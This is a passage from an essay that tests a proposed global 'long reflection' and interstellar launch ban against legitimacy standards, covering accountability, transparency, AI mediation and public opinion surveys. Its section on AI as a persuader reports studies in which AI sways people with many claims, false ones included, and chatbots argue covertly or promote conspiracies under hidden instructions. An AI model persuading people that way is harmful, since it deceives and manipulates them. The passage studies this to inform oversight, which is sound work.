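Institutional integrity requires that an institution's conduct not diverge grossly from its declared procedures and goals. The people running a reflection could violate this criterion by promising a narrow halt or an open debate and then doing something else.

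Buchanan and Keohane illustrate a failure of institutional integrity with the Oil-for-Food Programme, under which Iraq sold oil to buy food. The UN wanted to prevent malnutrition and counter Iraqi propaganda that blamed it for the deaths of hundreds of thousands of children, without relaxing the pressure on Saddam Hussein to give up his supposed weapons. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. Over half of these companies paid kickbacks or illegal surcharges to Saddam's circle. Some of the programme's administrators also profited, including at least one senior UN official. Buchanan and Keohane consider the most damning charge to be that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's own procedures for accountability.

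The programme still brought Iraqis a great deal of food, so an institution can provide a real benefit while lacking integrity. Buchanan and Keohane worry about a lack of integrity because it suggests that the people in charge are untrustworthy or grossly incompetent, and that nobody inside is correcting them. Integrity also gives people reason to expect an institution to keep working if its goals change. A state joining a reflection would rely on this more than a member of the World Trade Organization does, because the participants might change the goals as they learned more about what was valuable.

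An institution can fail in a less corrupt way by applying its rules unevenly. The political scientist Randall Stone found that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund went easier on borrowers that had rich and powerful patrons. The organisers of a reflection would do something similar if they punished the dictatorship for preparing an interstellar launch but overlooked American preparations for one. Karlsson Schaffer thinks that outsiders should, in principle, find it easier to check whether officials treat like cases alike than whether they have achieved their goals.

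He also suggests that an institution should not be able to pass the test by lowering its goals. For a reflection, though, modest promises may be the honest choice, because organisers probably could not keep a promise to deliver the truth about value. They could keep a promise to provide a halt and a forum, even if the participants never agreed on anything.

### Open debate and enforcement

Organisers who promise open inquiry do not necessarily contradict themselves by punishing states that stay away. It depends on what they punish and what they promised. Australia fines citizens who fail to vote without a good reason, but voters can cast a blank ballot, and the fine does not force anyone to hold a particular view. A reflection could likewise require states to send delegates but let those delegates sit in silence. The clergy might object even to that, but the organisers would have broken their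 word only if they had called participation voluntary.

Penalties based on what the delegates said would do much more damage. Suppose the organisers decided that the religious state's delegates were not reflecting in good faith and cut off that state's supply of advanced computer chips. Every other delegation would learn which opinions could be punished. From then on, the organisers could not tell whether people had changed their minds or were only being careful about what they said, which would defeat the purpose of asking them.

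Open debate is easier to reconcile with enforcement of the halt. Police arrest people for selling a drug while others campaign to legalise it, and both can continue for decades. Likewise, anyone should be able to argue for ending the launch ban without being suspected of planning to break it. Inspectors would still be tempted to suspect critics of the ban, because a government that denounces it is more likely to defy it. One safeguard would be to have separate organisations host the debate and inspect the launch sites, and to forbid the hosts to report what delegates say.

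The organisers would also need a workable way to end the ban. If they called it temporary but allowed a few members to extend it indefinitely, they would have the integrity problem as well as the one Hanson described. A fixed expiry date would help, because supporters of the ban would then have to win agreement to extend it.

Restrictions could defeat the purpose of the inquiry even if nobody acted dishonestly. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the concern that limits on material progress could undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. Buchanan and Keohane presume an institution illegitimate if its practices predictably undermine the goals that are supposed to justify it. A general ban on new technology would run that risk, but a ban on interstellar launches probably would not, since people can reason well without them.

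### Conclusions fixed by the design

A reflection could let everyone speak freely and still have a predetermined result. In *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel (2025) looks for ways to get AI companies, governments and the public to support a comprehensive reflection. He proposes building a viatopia that most people would find highly appealing and that would also move humanity towards a state where it would be likely to endorse whatever strategy the reflection produced. Society would be gently encouraged to converge on a happier, freer and morally wiser world.

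Arel states this aim openly and does not say what the strategy would be, so he is not hiding a conclusion. But organisers who advertised the appealing parts and did not mention the encouragement would fail the test of integrity. Even if they disclosed it, the religious state could reasonably ask whether its tradition had any chance of surviving. Arel wants the system to ensure that moral progress continues, with a flexible definition of progress. Whoever defined progress would have a good deal of influence over people's conclusions.

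People might have to make some of these choices before the reflection started. *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an objection by Felix Stocker and Hanson that making the world safe would force people to make the decisions they were supposed to leave for later. For example, a government that built AI systems to prevent catastrophes would have to decide whose orders the systems obeyed and which risks justified overriding someone's freedom. The organisers could not then truthfully promise that every question remained open.

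Organisers could reduce this problem by publishing the choices already made and letting participants challenge them. They could also run the deliberation several times under different rules, which might be cheap if AI systems did much of the work. In one version people could speak as individuals, and in another as families or congregations. If the conclusions changed with the rules, the organisers would know that the rules had partly determined them. The clergy would find it much harder to say that the organisers had rigged the result if rules the clergy had written led to the same conclusions.

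## Openness to outside scrutiny and revision

A government that suspected the organisers of rigging the reflection would have trouble checking. Outsiders can see whether a state has signed a treaty or holds elections, but an institution's officials know far more than outsiders about whether it harms people, delivers what it promised or follows its own rules. Buchanan and Keohane address this problem with the epistemic virtues.

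### Accountability to the wrong people

Accountability consists of standards that officials have to meet, information that lets others judge whether they have met them, and sanctions for failing. Buchanan and Keohane think that most global institutions have some accountability, contrary to a common criticism, but that they are often accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank has traditionally answered to its biggest donor countries, so it has to act in line with their interests, at least where they agree. This does not ensure that the people affected by its decisions have any say, and making it more accountable to donors could entrench the problem.

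A reflection could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a few rich governments and AI companies paid for it and supplied the computers. These funders could set targets, read every report and cut off the money if they were unhappy. The organisers would be highly accountable to the funders, but nobody in the three test states would have any influence over the organisers.

Buchanan and Keohane require that people be able to challenge and revise an institution's terms of accountability, meaning who should hold it to account, by what standards and on whose behalf. They do not specify these terms exactly, because people disagree about what global institutions are for and so will disagree about the terms too. The organisers of a reflection might begin by answering only to governments, for example, and critics might later persuade them to answer to religious communities or digital minds as well.

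Karlsson Schaffer objects that this only moves the dispute up a level, because someone still has to decide who may take part in revising the terms. He also thinks that Buchanan and Keohane make accountability sound too much like a discussion. In his view, accountability means that officials face consequences when people reject their reasons. Choe (2012) makes a related complaint in *Just International Normative Structure*, arguing that the standard lacks means of enforcement and procedures for impartial review. A poor country that borrows from the World Bank has nothing comparable to the lending laws and constitution that protect a poor borrower at an American bank.

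Buchanan and Keohane expect independent groups to do most of the monitoring and national legislatures to impose most of the sanctions. This would work for the non-liberal democracy, whose parliament could withhold money from the reflection. The religious state could do little except walk out, which would have no formal weight.

An independent panel that could suspend proceedings would fill part of this gap, if any state or community could appeal to it. Governments would argue about who sat on the panel, but they might agree on that more easily than on what is valuable. Companies from rival countries often resolve commercial disputes by each choosing one arbitrator and letting those two choose a third.

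### Why publishing everything is not enough

The organisers could publish everything that millions of participants said without informing the public. Information helps people hold an institution to account only if it is easy to get, someone has compiled and explained it, it reaches the people who are supposed to act on it, and those people want to use it. Buchanan and Keohane call transparency narrow when it serves only those who already have an official role in judging the institution, and broad when it also serves everyone else, including people who want to attack the institution's basic goals.

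Officials also have to justify their most important and controversial policies in public and give critics time to reply. The authors suggest adapting the notice and comment procedures of domestic administrative law, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and considers the public's objections before making it final. Timing would be a serious problem for a five-year reflection. If AI systems produced a century's worth of argument in a few months, a three-month comment period would be useless to a small foreign ministry without comparable AI systems to help it read.

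Openness can also do harm. Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist David Stasavage, who found that negotiating in public encourages representatives to posture and makes talks more likely to break down. A cleric from the religious state, for example, could hardly concede a point about scripture with his congregation watching. Buchanan and Keohane therefore support a very strong presumption in favour of transparency, which good reasons can rebut. The organisers might hold some discussions in private and publish the arguments without names, as long as they made their own decisions in the open.

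These requirements add up to three epistemic virtues:

1. The institution produces reliable information about what it wants everyone to coordinate on, and gets it to the right people.
2. It gives those who currently hold it to account the information they need, in a form they can use.
3. It lets outsiders contest and revise the terms of accountability, which requires broad transparency.

For a launch ban, the information about coordination would include what counts as a launch and which countries were preparing for one. A reflection that published this promptly but ignored everyone who questioned the ban's purpose would meet only part of what Buchanan and Keohane require.

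Outsiders can learn something from an institution's refusal to share information. If a seller won't let a mechanic examine a used car, the buyer can fairly assume the worst. Buchanan and Keohane take this analogy from the economist George Akerlof and apply it to institutions that persistently withhold information. It may be very hard to establish that officials broke their own rules, but it is much easier to notice that they won't answer questions about it. A refusal is not proof of wrongdoing, since an AI company might hide the workings of its model because it fears that competitors will copy them. The religious state could accept that explanation as sincere and still decline to rely on a model that nobody it trusted had examined.

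### Who does the checking

External epistemic actors are the people and organisations outside an institution who gather, check, interpret and spread information about it. Buchanan and Keohane want these outsiders' interests to differ from the institution's, because otherwise their checks would be worth little.

No single outside group needs complete information to scrutinize an institution. One group may study its budget and another its effects on villagers, while a third puts the findings together. Officials know that many people are collecting information, but not who has which piece or when someone will combine the pieces and cause a scandal. Buchanan and Keohane call this productive uncertainty, because it gives officials a reason to behave well even when nobody is watching closely.

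AI could strengthen or weaken this effect. A small charity with a good model could combine thousands of documents that it would once have taken years to read. But the organisers could use a better model to work out what their critics had already discovered, which would end their uncertainty. The charity would probably need access to AI about as capable as the organisers'.

### Speaking for people in closed societies

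Many governments restrict the organisations that this model depends on. Since 2017 China has required foreign non-governmental organisations to register with the police. Russia's Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, the country's best-known human rights group, in 2021. Elected governments also impose restrictions. In India, Amnesty International stopped its work in 2020 after the authorities froze its bank accounts.

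In *Globalisation, Legitimacy and Public Deliberation*, Afnan treats the choice of speakers as a basic question that theories of global deliberation have not yet answered well. The choice is hardest when the speakers must represent people living under a dictatorship. Exiles can speak freely, but they are often the ruler's strongest opponents and may have lost touch with those who stayed. Iraqi exiles gave Western governments false reports about Saddam Hussein's weapons before the 2003 invasion. Foreign campaigners have less reason to want power in the country, but they depend on donors elsewhere. Confidential interviews with citizens chosen by lot would be better evidence, if the organisers could reach them without exposing them to the police.

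In the religious state, the obvious candidates are seminaries, guilds, charities and the community councils that the government already consults. Some of them may have no independence from the clergy. A seminary that depends on the government is an unreliable source on what ordinary believers want, but it could still be an excellent critic of the reflection, because it has every reason to look for flaws and no loyalty to the organisers. Buchanan and Keohane define external epistemic actors broadly enough to include such a seminary.

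In practice, the standard could easily favour the kind of campaigning organisation common in liberal countries, even though it does not inherently do so. Those organisations have the money, staff and command of English to make themselves heard. Buchanan and Keohane do not currently require everyone whom an institution affects to take part in evaluating it, although they expect opportunities for participation to grow. Until they do, people whose governments silence them may have few advocates abroad as well as no say at home.

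The requirement still does these people more good than harm. Without it, the dictator would be the only source of information about what his subjects thought. The non-liberal democracy loses little, because its parties and congregations can already speak. How much the religious state loses depends largely on whether the organisers listen to unfamiliar institutions. They could fund translation and travel for seminaries as easily as for human rights groups.

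### AI as a mediator

AI could make a worldwide deliberation more practical by summarising more views than anyone has time to read. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an early version of this idea in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who emphasised the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding.

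Participants in Britain worked in groups of up to five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and a ranked-voting rule combined these predictions to choose the drafts that the group saw. The participants then ranked those drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used these criticisms to produce revised statements for another vote. Each question took about 15 minutes.

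In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was fairly modest; *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts it at just over 56%. Tessler and his coauthors also found that the groups were less divided afterwards, while people who only shared their opinions with one another were not.

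Two years later, members of the team took a more cautious view in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). The machine did not check the facts behind anyone's opinion. It weighed majority and minority views in proportion at first, but gave minorities extra weight after processing the criticisms. The researchers had trained it on 2,110 people in Britain, with too few over 65, and had tested it only on small groups. With thousands of participants, a system designed to win endorsement might produce short, bland statements with so little content that everyone could accept them.

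For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a thousand people into a hundred tables of ten. The machine would identify common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level and see where their views had dropped out. The researchers also say that states might use such a system in negotiations if all parties agreed beforehand.

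Other researchers doubt that agreement is the right target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's (2025) argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never meant consensus to be the goal that structures a discussion. This problem would be serious in a reflection on values, because a mediator that chose statements most people would endorse would tend to drop the clergy's claim that God has settled the ultimate ends. The designers could avoid this by having the mediator report disagreements as well, as Tessler and colleagues propose.

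People may not want an AI mediator even if it works. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Respondents judged the idea without seeing what such a system could produce, so experience might change their minds.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further by exploring AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because even with the best mediator, participants still have a lot to read and write. A reflection that fitted centuries of thought into a few years would probably need something similar. The religious state would then have to ask whether the AI representing its farmers argued as they would, and the farmers themselves could follow only a tiny part of the debate.

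### AI as a persuader

A system that can explain people's views to one another can also change those views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and been paid to research them.

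| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children.

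The AI persuaded people more than the coached debaters did, mainly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and tied with the debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell when they were hearing more false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

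Hidden persuasion seems much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which argued covertly against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that the large effects in studies have carried over to the real world.

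This is less reassuring for a reflection than for an election. Voters can close the chat window, but participants in a reflection would have agreed to discuss their values, perhaps many times over several years. Their situation would resemble the open conversation more than the covert one. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. Experiments on economic policy also do not show how easily an AI could change someone's religion, which is probably much harder than changing their views on policy.

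A reflection is partly meant to change minds. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The distinction is clear in principle, but few people can inspect 37 claims in 14 minutes, and people may not try very hard either. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which an AI wrote all the replies but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they assumed it could not change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

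### What a sceptical state would need to inspect

The religious state would first want to see the instructions that the organisers gave the AI. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in a theory, depending on their instructions. Telling them to use only accurate information made the misleading versions far less effective. A sentence or two of hidden instructions could therefore greatly change what participants believe.

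The choice of model also matters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone had equal access, suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A state would want to know whether the official model defended revealed law as well as it defended individual choice. Its own scholars could test this by asking the model for the best case on each side.

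With a mediator like the Habermas Machine, inspectors would also need the voting rule, the training data and the predicted rankings. The predictions might be less accurate for people who spoke an unfamiliar language or reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and the system would then unintentionally misreport their votes. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes a sample "system card" for the Habermas Machine, a short public document that sets out what the system does, what it leaves out and where people need to supervise it. Such a card would help, but the system's provider would have written it, so the state would also need experts and AI tools of its own choosing, and a way to confirm that the model they examined was the one in use.

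Participants also deserve to know what the AI is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot was less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested when people were told that it intended to persuade them. The organisers could go further and slow the AI down to a human pace, but they would lose some of the speed that makes a short reflection possible.

Full access for every government would be dangerous. If the dictator could read the raw conversations as an inspector, he could find out which of his subjects had criticised him. He could also order his delegates to misstate their views, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes people are sincere. Instead, auditors chosen jointly by several states could examine the records and publish their findings without naming participants. Each participant could check the record of her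 own contributions. The dictator might say he distrusted any system he could not inspect himself, but the religious state would have less reason to agree if its own experts were among the auditors.

### Conclusions that people cannot take back

The complex standard assumes that an institution can correct its mistakes. This is partly why Buchanan and Keohane can accept imperfect institutions and uncertain goals. If a trade rule turns out to hurt poor farmers, critics can show this and members can change it. But if the reflection concluded that humanity should send self-copying probes to other galaxies, and somebody launched them, critics who later found an error could get the conclusion changed but could not recall the probes. It would also be hard to punish officials for a mistake that took a thousand years to appear.

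Governments already make some irreversible decisions together, sometimes very reluctantly. After the eradication of smallpox, the United States and Russia kept the last official stocks of the virus. In 1996 the World Health Assembly recommended destroying them in June 1999. It postponed the date in 1999 and again in 2002 because some scientists wanted to keep the virus for research on drugs and vaccines, although it might escape from a laboratory. In 2017 news broke that Canadian researchers had rebuilt a related virus, horsepox, from DNA ordered by mail. This suggested that destroying the smallpox stocks might not be as final as people had thought, so the delay had given governments time to learn something that changed the decision.

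A long period without objections is evidence for a conclusion only if people were able to object. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance that one of the reflection's conclusions contains a serious error, and that open criticism would have a 10% chance of exposing such an error in each decade. If nobody has found an error after a century, the chance that there is one has fallen to about 8%. After three centuries it is about 1%. If the organisers silence their critics, or the critics cannot see the evidence, the chance stays at 20% however long everyone waits. The calculation assumes that critics never raise false alarms, and nobody could really know the numbers.

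A successful reflection could also lose its outside critics. Buchanan and Keohane's standard for legitimacy requires external actors whose commitments differ from the institution's. If everyone came to share the reflection's conclusions, nobody would have a strong motive to look for mistakes, and an error that AI advisers had introduced early on might survive because all the checkers believed it. So the organisers would have reason to want communities like the religious state to stay outside the consensus, even if they thought the clergy were wrong about nearly everything.

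The organisers could make irreversible acts rarer and smaller. They could require a long wait between reaching a conclusion and acting on it, followed by a fresh decision by people who had not taken part in the original one. They could allow a single settlement in a nearby star system before permitting thousands, as long as the settlers could not launch probes of their own. They could prefer conclusions that left later generations with a choice. Even the clergy, who deny that ultimate ends are open to revision, could support such precautions.

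No interval would remove the problem completely, because at some point people either launch or don't, and waiting forever is also a choice. A ban on launches fits the complex standard much better than an order to launch, because people could lift a mistaken ban having lost very little, whereas the institution's openness would help them discover a mistaken launch but not undo it. The organisers would therefore need much stronger grounds for carrying out an irreversible conclusion than for asking states to wait, and an open procedure alone would not be enough.

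## Whether governments and publics would accept it

A launch ban could seem to meet the standards for legitimacy and still fail because the few governments able to launch ignored it. Whether states believe an institution is legitimate is a separate question from whether it has the right to rule, but Buchanan and Keohane's argument from coordination connects the two. If too few states believe an institution is legitimate, it will achieve little and will probably fail the test of comparative benefit.

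This gives powerful doubters an influence that Buchanan and Keohane wanted to deny them. Those doubters include the dictator in the third test state, if he has rockets. A ban needs acceptance from only the right few governments, but a worldwide discussion of values needs it from far more people, because they would have to take part.

A government may reject the reflection even if its public would not. In the religious state, the clergy might refuse while most villagers would welcome it, or the clergy might be curious and the villagers appalled. Organisers could gauge governments' views from official statements and the public's from surveys, though neither source is fully reliable.

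### What China objects to

China matters most here because it has a large space programme, holds no competitive national elections, and has long published its views on how the world should make rules. When Xi Jinping proposed the Global Civilization Initiative in March 2023, he named peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom as values common to humanity, and asked countries not to impose their own values or models on others. So Beijing accepts that people share values but rejects the idea that any one country may define them for the rest.

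Xi added a Global Governance Initiative in 2025. The State Council Information Office's *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a Chinese government white paper, explains its five concepts: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real actions. The first, sovereign equality, means that every country, whatever its size or wealth, is equally entitled to take part in global governance, and that powerful countries should not press their rules on others.

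All of this is compatible with supporting global institutions. The Chinese government wants to reform the UN system, not replace it, and points out that its share of the UN's regular budget rose from under 1% in 2000 to over 20% in 2025. It also asks for new law in areas that lack it, including outer space, to keep them from becoming arenas of rivalry. An agreed halt to interstellar launches would fit that request quite well.

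Beijing would respond differently to the other demands. It promotes dialogue between civilisations, so it might take part in a reflection where states or cultures spoke as units. But it also upholds non-interference in internal affairs, which would be hard to reconcile with letting in uncensored information. It would surely object to the complex standard's consent requirement, because counting only the consent of democracies is close to what the State Council Information Office condemns as dominance by a few countries.

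Official texts show what a government wants others to think, and it may act differently. The white paper says that international law should apply equally and never selectively, but in 2016 China refused to accept a tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

### Objections at the UN

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Every member state may join, but the Dialogue cannot bind any of them. Governments had planned it in a digital agreement they adopted in September 2024 along with the UN's Pact for the Future.

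Just before that adoption, Russia proposed an amendment to keep the UN out of matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved to set the amendment aside, and the Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7. Iran and North Korea were among the six states that sided with Russia. The vote shows that most non-liberal governments would not block an agreement over non-interference. It does not show that 143 governments would accept interference, because the UN Charter already contains nearly the same words as the amendment.

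The bluntest objection to global authority over AI came from a liberal democracy, the United States. In September 2025, the month the UN launched the Dialogue, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. That objection would apply to a launch ban even if nobody mentioned values. China says it wants the UN to play the central role, and it might stop objecting if the organisers dropped the demands that touch its domestic order.

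### An AI organisation without a values test

China has also founded its own organisation. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plans for it with fourteen other AI agreements and bodies. They scored each one's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN Dialogue 0 and the European Union's AI Act −2. All eight Western or like-minded bodies had negative scores.

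WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI differ mainly in who may join. The Global Partnership, which mostly rich democracies founded in 2020, defines itself by its members' shared democratic values. WAICO is open to any sovereign state. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, based their scores on their own judgement and had only China's stated plans as evidence. But they also predicted that WAICO would attract developing countries, impose no political condition and share few members with the Global Partnership, all of which others could check.

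The first results bear them out. Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more soon joined, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a report from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The agreement affirms respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". Nearly all the members are in Asia, Africa or Latin America, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had also joined the Global Partnership.

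The list includes Belarus, Cuba and Myanmar, but also Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which hold competitive elections. Many of these governments may simply want access to technology, since WAICO's first priority is to train people and spread AI to countries that lack it. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said at the conference after the signing that every nation needs a seat at the table.

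Joining requires little of a government, because WAICO's announced work consists of training, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN. Membership is therefore weak evidence that these states would obey a rule they disliked. It is also unclear how equal the members will be. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be truly pluralist or will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. Beijing tells other countries to work through the UN instead of duplicating what already exists, but it set up WAICO outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) notes.

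The reflection could admit any state, as WAICO does, without giving up anything essential, because the complex standard sets no entry requirements for states. A dictatorship might later object that it could speak but its consent did not count toward the reflection's legitimacy, and that would be harder to resolve.

### What makes a global body seem legitimate

Publics judge global institutions both by how they work and by what they achieve. In late 2016 the pollster YouGov asked about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States to rate, from 0 to 10, their confidence in the International Monetary Fund and in the UN's work on conflict and climate change. A control group got only the question. Everyone else first read a short, randomly assigned statement that described one good quality of the organisation, such as holding its meetings in public.

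| Quality in the statement | Average gain in confidence |
|---|---|
| Strengthens democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Makes decisions efficiently | 0.46 |
| Makes decisions openly | 0.43 |
| Distributes benefits equally | 0.38 |
| Solves the problem | 0.37 |
| Gives countries an equal say | 0.26 |

The effects look small, but the largest is about the size of the existing gap in confidence between the Security Council and the International Monetary Fund. They varied by subject. For the Fund, every statement except the one about an equal say raised confidence. On conflict, only the two statements about democracy and openness clearly raised it, and on climate change none did.

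A new reflection would have no achievements to point to, so its organisers would have to win people over with its procedures. They would also have to decide whether to say that it strengthens democracy at home. That was the most effective statement about an organisation in these four countries, all of which held competitive elections, but the rulers of the religious state would take it as a threat.

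Surveys in Germany and the United States suggest that people have less confidence in an organisation if it has extensive authority over its members, and more confidence if it keeps the peace than if it promotes free trade. A launch ban that prevented a dangerous race would benefit from this preference for peace. But an organisation that also enforced conclusions about how to live would need much more authority, so people would have less confidence in it.

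People also care who leads an institution. In *China's Leadership of IOs*, Arias and Hulvey (2024) ran an experiment in Brazil and France and found that Chinese leadership of the UN improved China's reputation but made the UN seem less legitimate. American leadership also made the UN seem less legitimate. If the United States and China designed the reflection together, they might secure their own compliance, which a ban needs most, but lose trust in almost every other country.

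### Support for a world government

Many scholars assume that people everywhere would reject a world government. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021 to test this assumption. They showed randomly chosen groups different versions of the idea and asked how strongly people supported or opposed it on a six-point scale with no neutral option.

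One group read only about "a world government". A second read about a democratic one that would represent people through free and fair elections or other kinds of participation. A third read about one that would have the right and the power to deal with global issues like climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. A fourth read a combination of the second and third descriptions. In the last survey round, some people read versions about the COVID-19 pandemic instead.

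With each country counted equally, 52% opposed the unspecified world government. Support was 67% for a democratic version, 66% for one limited to global issues and 69% for one that was both. When Ghassim and Pauli weighted countries by population, even the unspecified version had 58% support. Whether a majority supported it therefore depends on how countries are weighted, as does the outcome when democracies disagree under the complex standard.

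The results for some of the countries show that the form of government predicts opinion poorly. The freedom scores come from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties from 0 to 100. The support figures are for the combined version, and the last column covers all versions.

| Country | Freedom score | Support | Skipped the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 | 71% | 0% |
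| Egypt | 18 | 82% | 1% |
| Russia | 20 | 56% | 0% |
| Turkey | 32 | 72% | 0.3% |
| India | 67 | 80% | 0% |
| South Korea | 83 | 76% | 0.3% |
| United States | 86 | 45% | 31% |

Across the 17 countries, average support for the combined version was about 64% in free countries and 74% in the others. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people with few freedoms hope to gain some from a world government, while people who already have them fear losing them. That is plausible, but freer countries also tend to be richer, and the link between freedom and support for this version was inconsistent once the researchers controlled for wealth, power and population. The United States was the only country where a majority opposed each version.

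These majorities supported a government with limited tasks. The questions mentioned peace and poverty, but not religion or the purpose of life. The results are some evidence that people would accept a halt that would prevent conflict, but hardly any that they would accept a worldwide revision of values. Many supporters were also lukewarm. In China, 39% chose "somewhat support" and only 6% chose "strongly support".

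### Answers under censorship

The Chinese figure would be striking if it were reliable, because Beijing has not proposed anything like an elected world government. Participation was voluntary and anonymous, but people in China or Egypt might not trust an online survey's promise of anonymity.

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how much people hide. They show one group several harmless statements and a second group the same statements plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many each person agrees with. If the second group's average is 0.6 higher, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has had to say whether they do. When Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg did this in a Chinese web survey, support for the regime was about 25 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. Timothy Frye and colleagues found a much smaller gap for Vladimir Putin's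 popularity in Russia in 2015, so no single correction will work for every country.

If support for a world government were overstated by 25 points, China's 71% would fall to 46% and Egypt's 82% to 57%. But support could also be understated. Chinese officials often speak of humanity's shared future, which might make it feel safe to agree with global government, but a reference to free elections might make agreement feel risky.

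Nobody in the Chinese or Russian samples skipped the question, but this is weak evidence of fear, because nobody in the Indian sample skipped it either, and only one person did in each of the Argentine and Spanish samples. All five countries were in the same round of surveys.

Comparisons between versions within a country are more reliable than the totals, because random assignment gives each group about the same share of frightened people. The comparison still fails if the added words themselves frighten people. So in China, the effect of mentioning climate change is easier to interpret than the effect of mentioning elections.

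Even an honest answer may rest on one side of an argument. Someone who has read only the official account of foreign institutions can sincerely reject them, but might think differently after hearing that account criticized. The surveys also missed people without internet access, whose views in Egypt or Kenya may differ a good deal from those of people online.

### From acceptance to authority

Public opinion on a launch ban matters mainly where it can influence a government that has rockets. Present evidence suggests that the United States would be harder to persuade than China, since its government opposes central control of AI and most American survey respondents rejected even a democratic world government. A survey about launches might give a different result, because people could dislike a world government and still want their rivals to stay out of other solar systems. An American refusal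 could make the ban less effective. Unlike a Chinese refusal, it would also count under the complex standard, so it could weaken the ban's claim to democratic consent.

Surveys could be more useful in the religious state than in the dictatorship, because they could help outsiders tell whether the clergy speak for the population. If a well-designed list experiment found that 80% of the people also objected to reopening ultimate questions, the organisers could no longer dismiss the objection as the clergy's own. If only 20% objected, the organisers would have good reason to give the refusal less weight, and the clergy would have to explain whom they were representing. In the dictatorship, even a reliable poll might show only what people believed after years of propaganda.

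However, popularity could not give the reflection the right to rule. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) distinguish research that maps and explains global rules from research that judges them by standards such as democracy and justice. A survey is research of the first kind. It can measure how much people trust the organisers, but not whether the organisers deserve that trust. Answering a pollster also falls far short of consenting to be ruled, and a majority's answer cannot bind everyone else.

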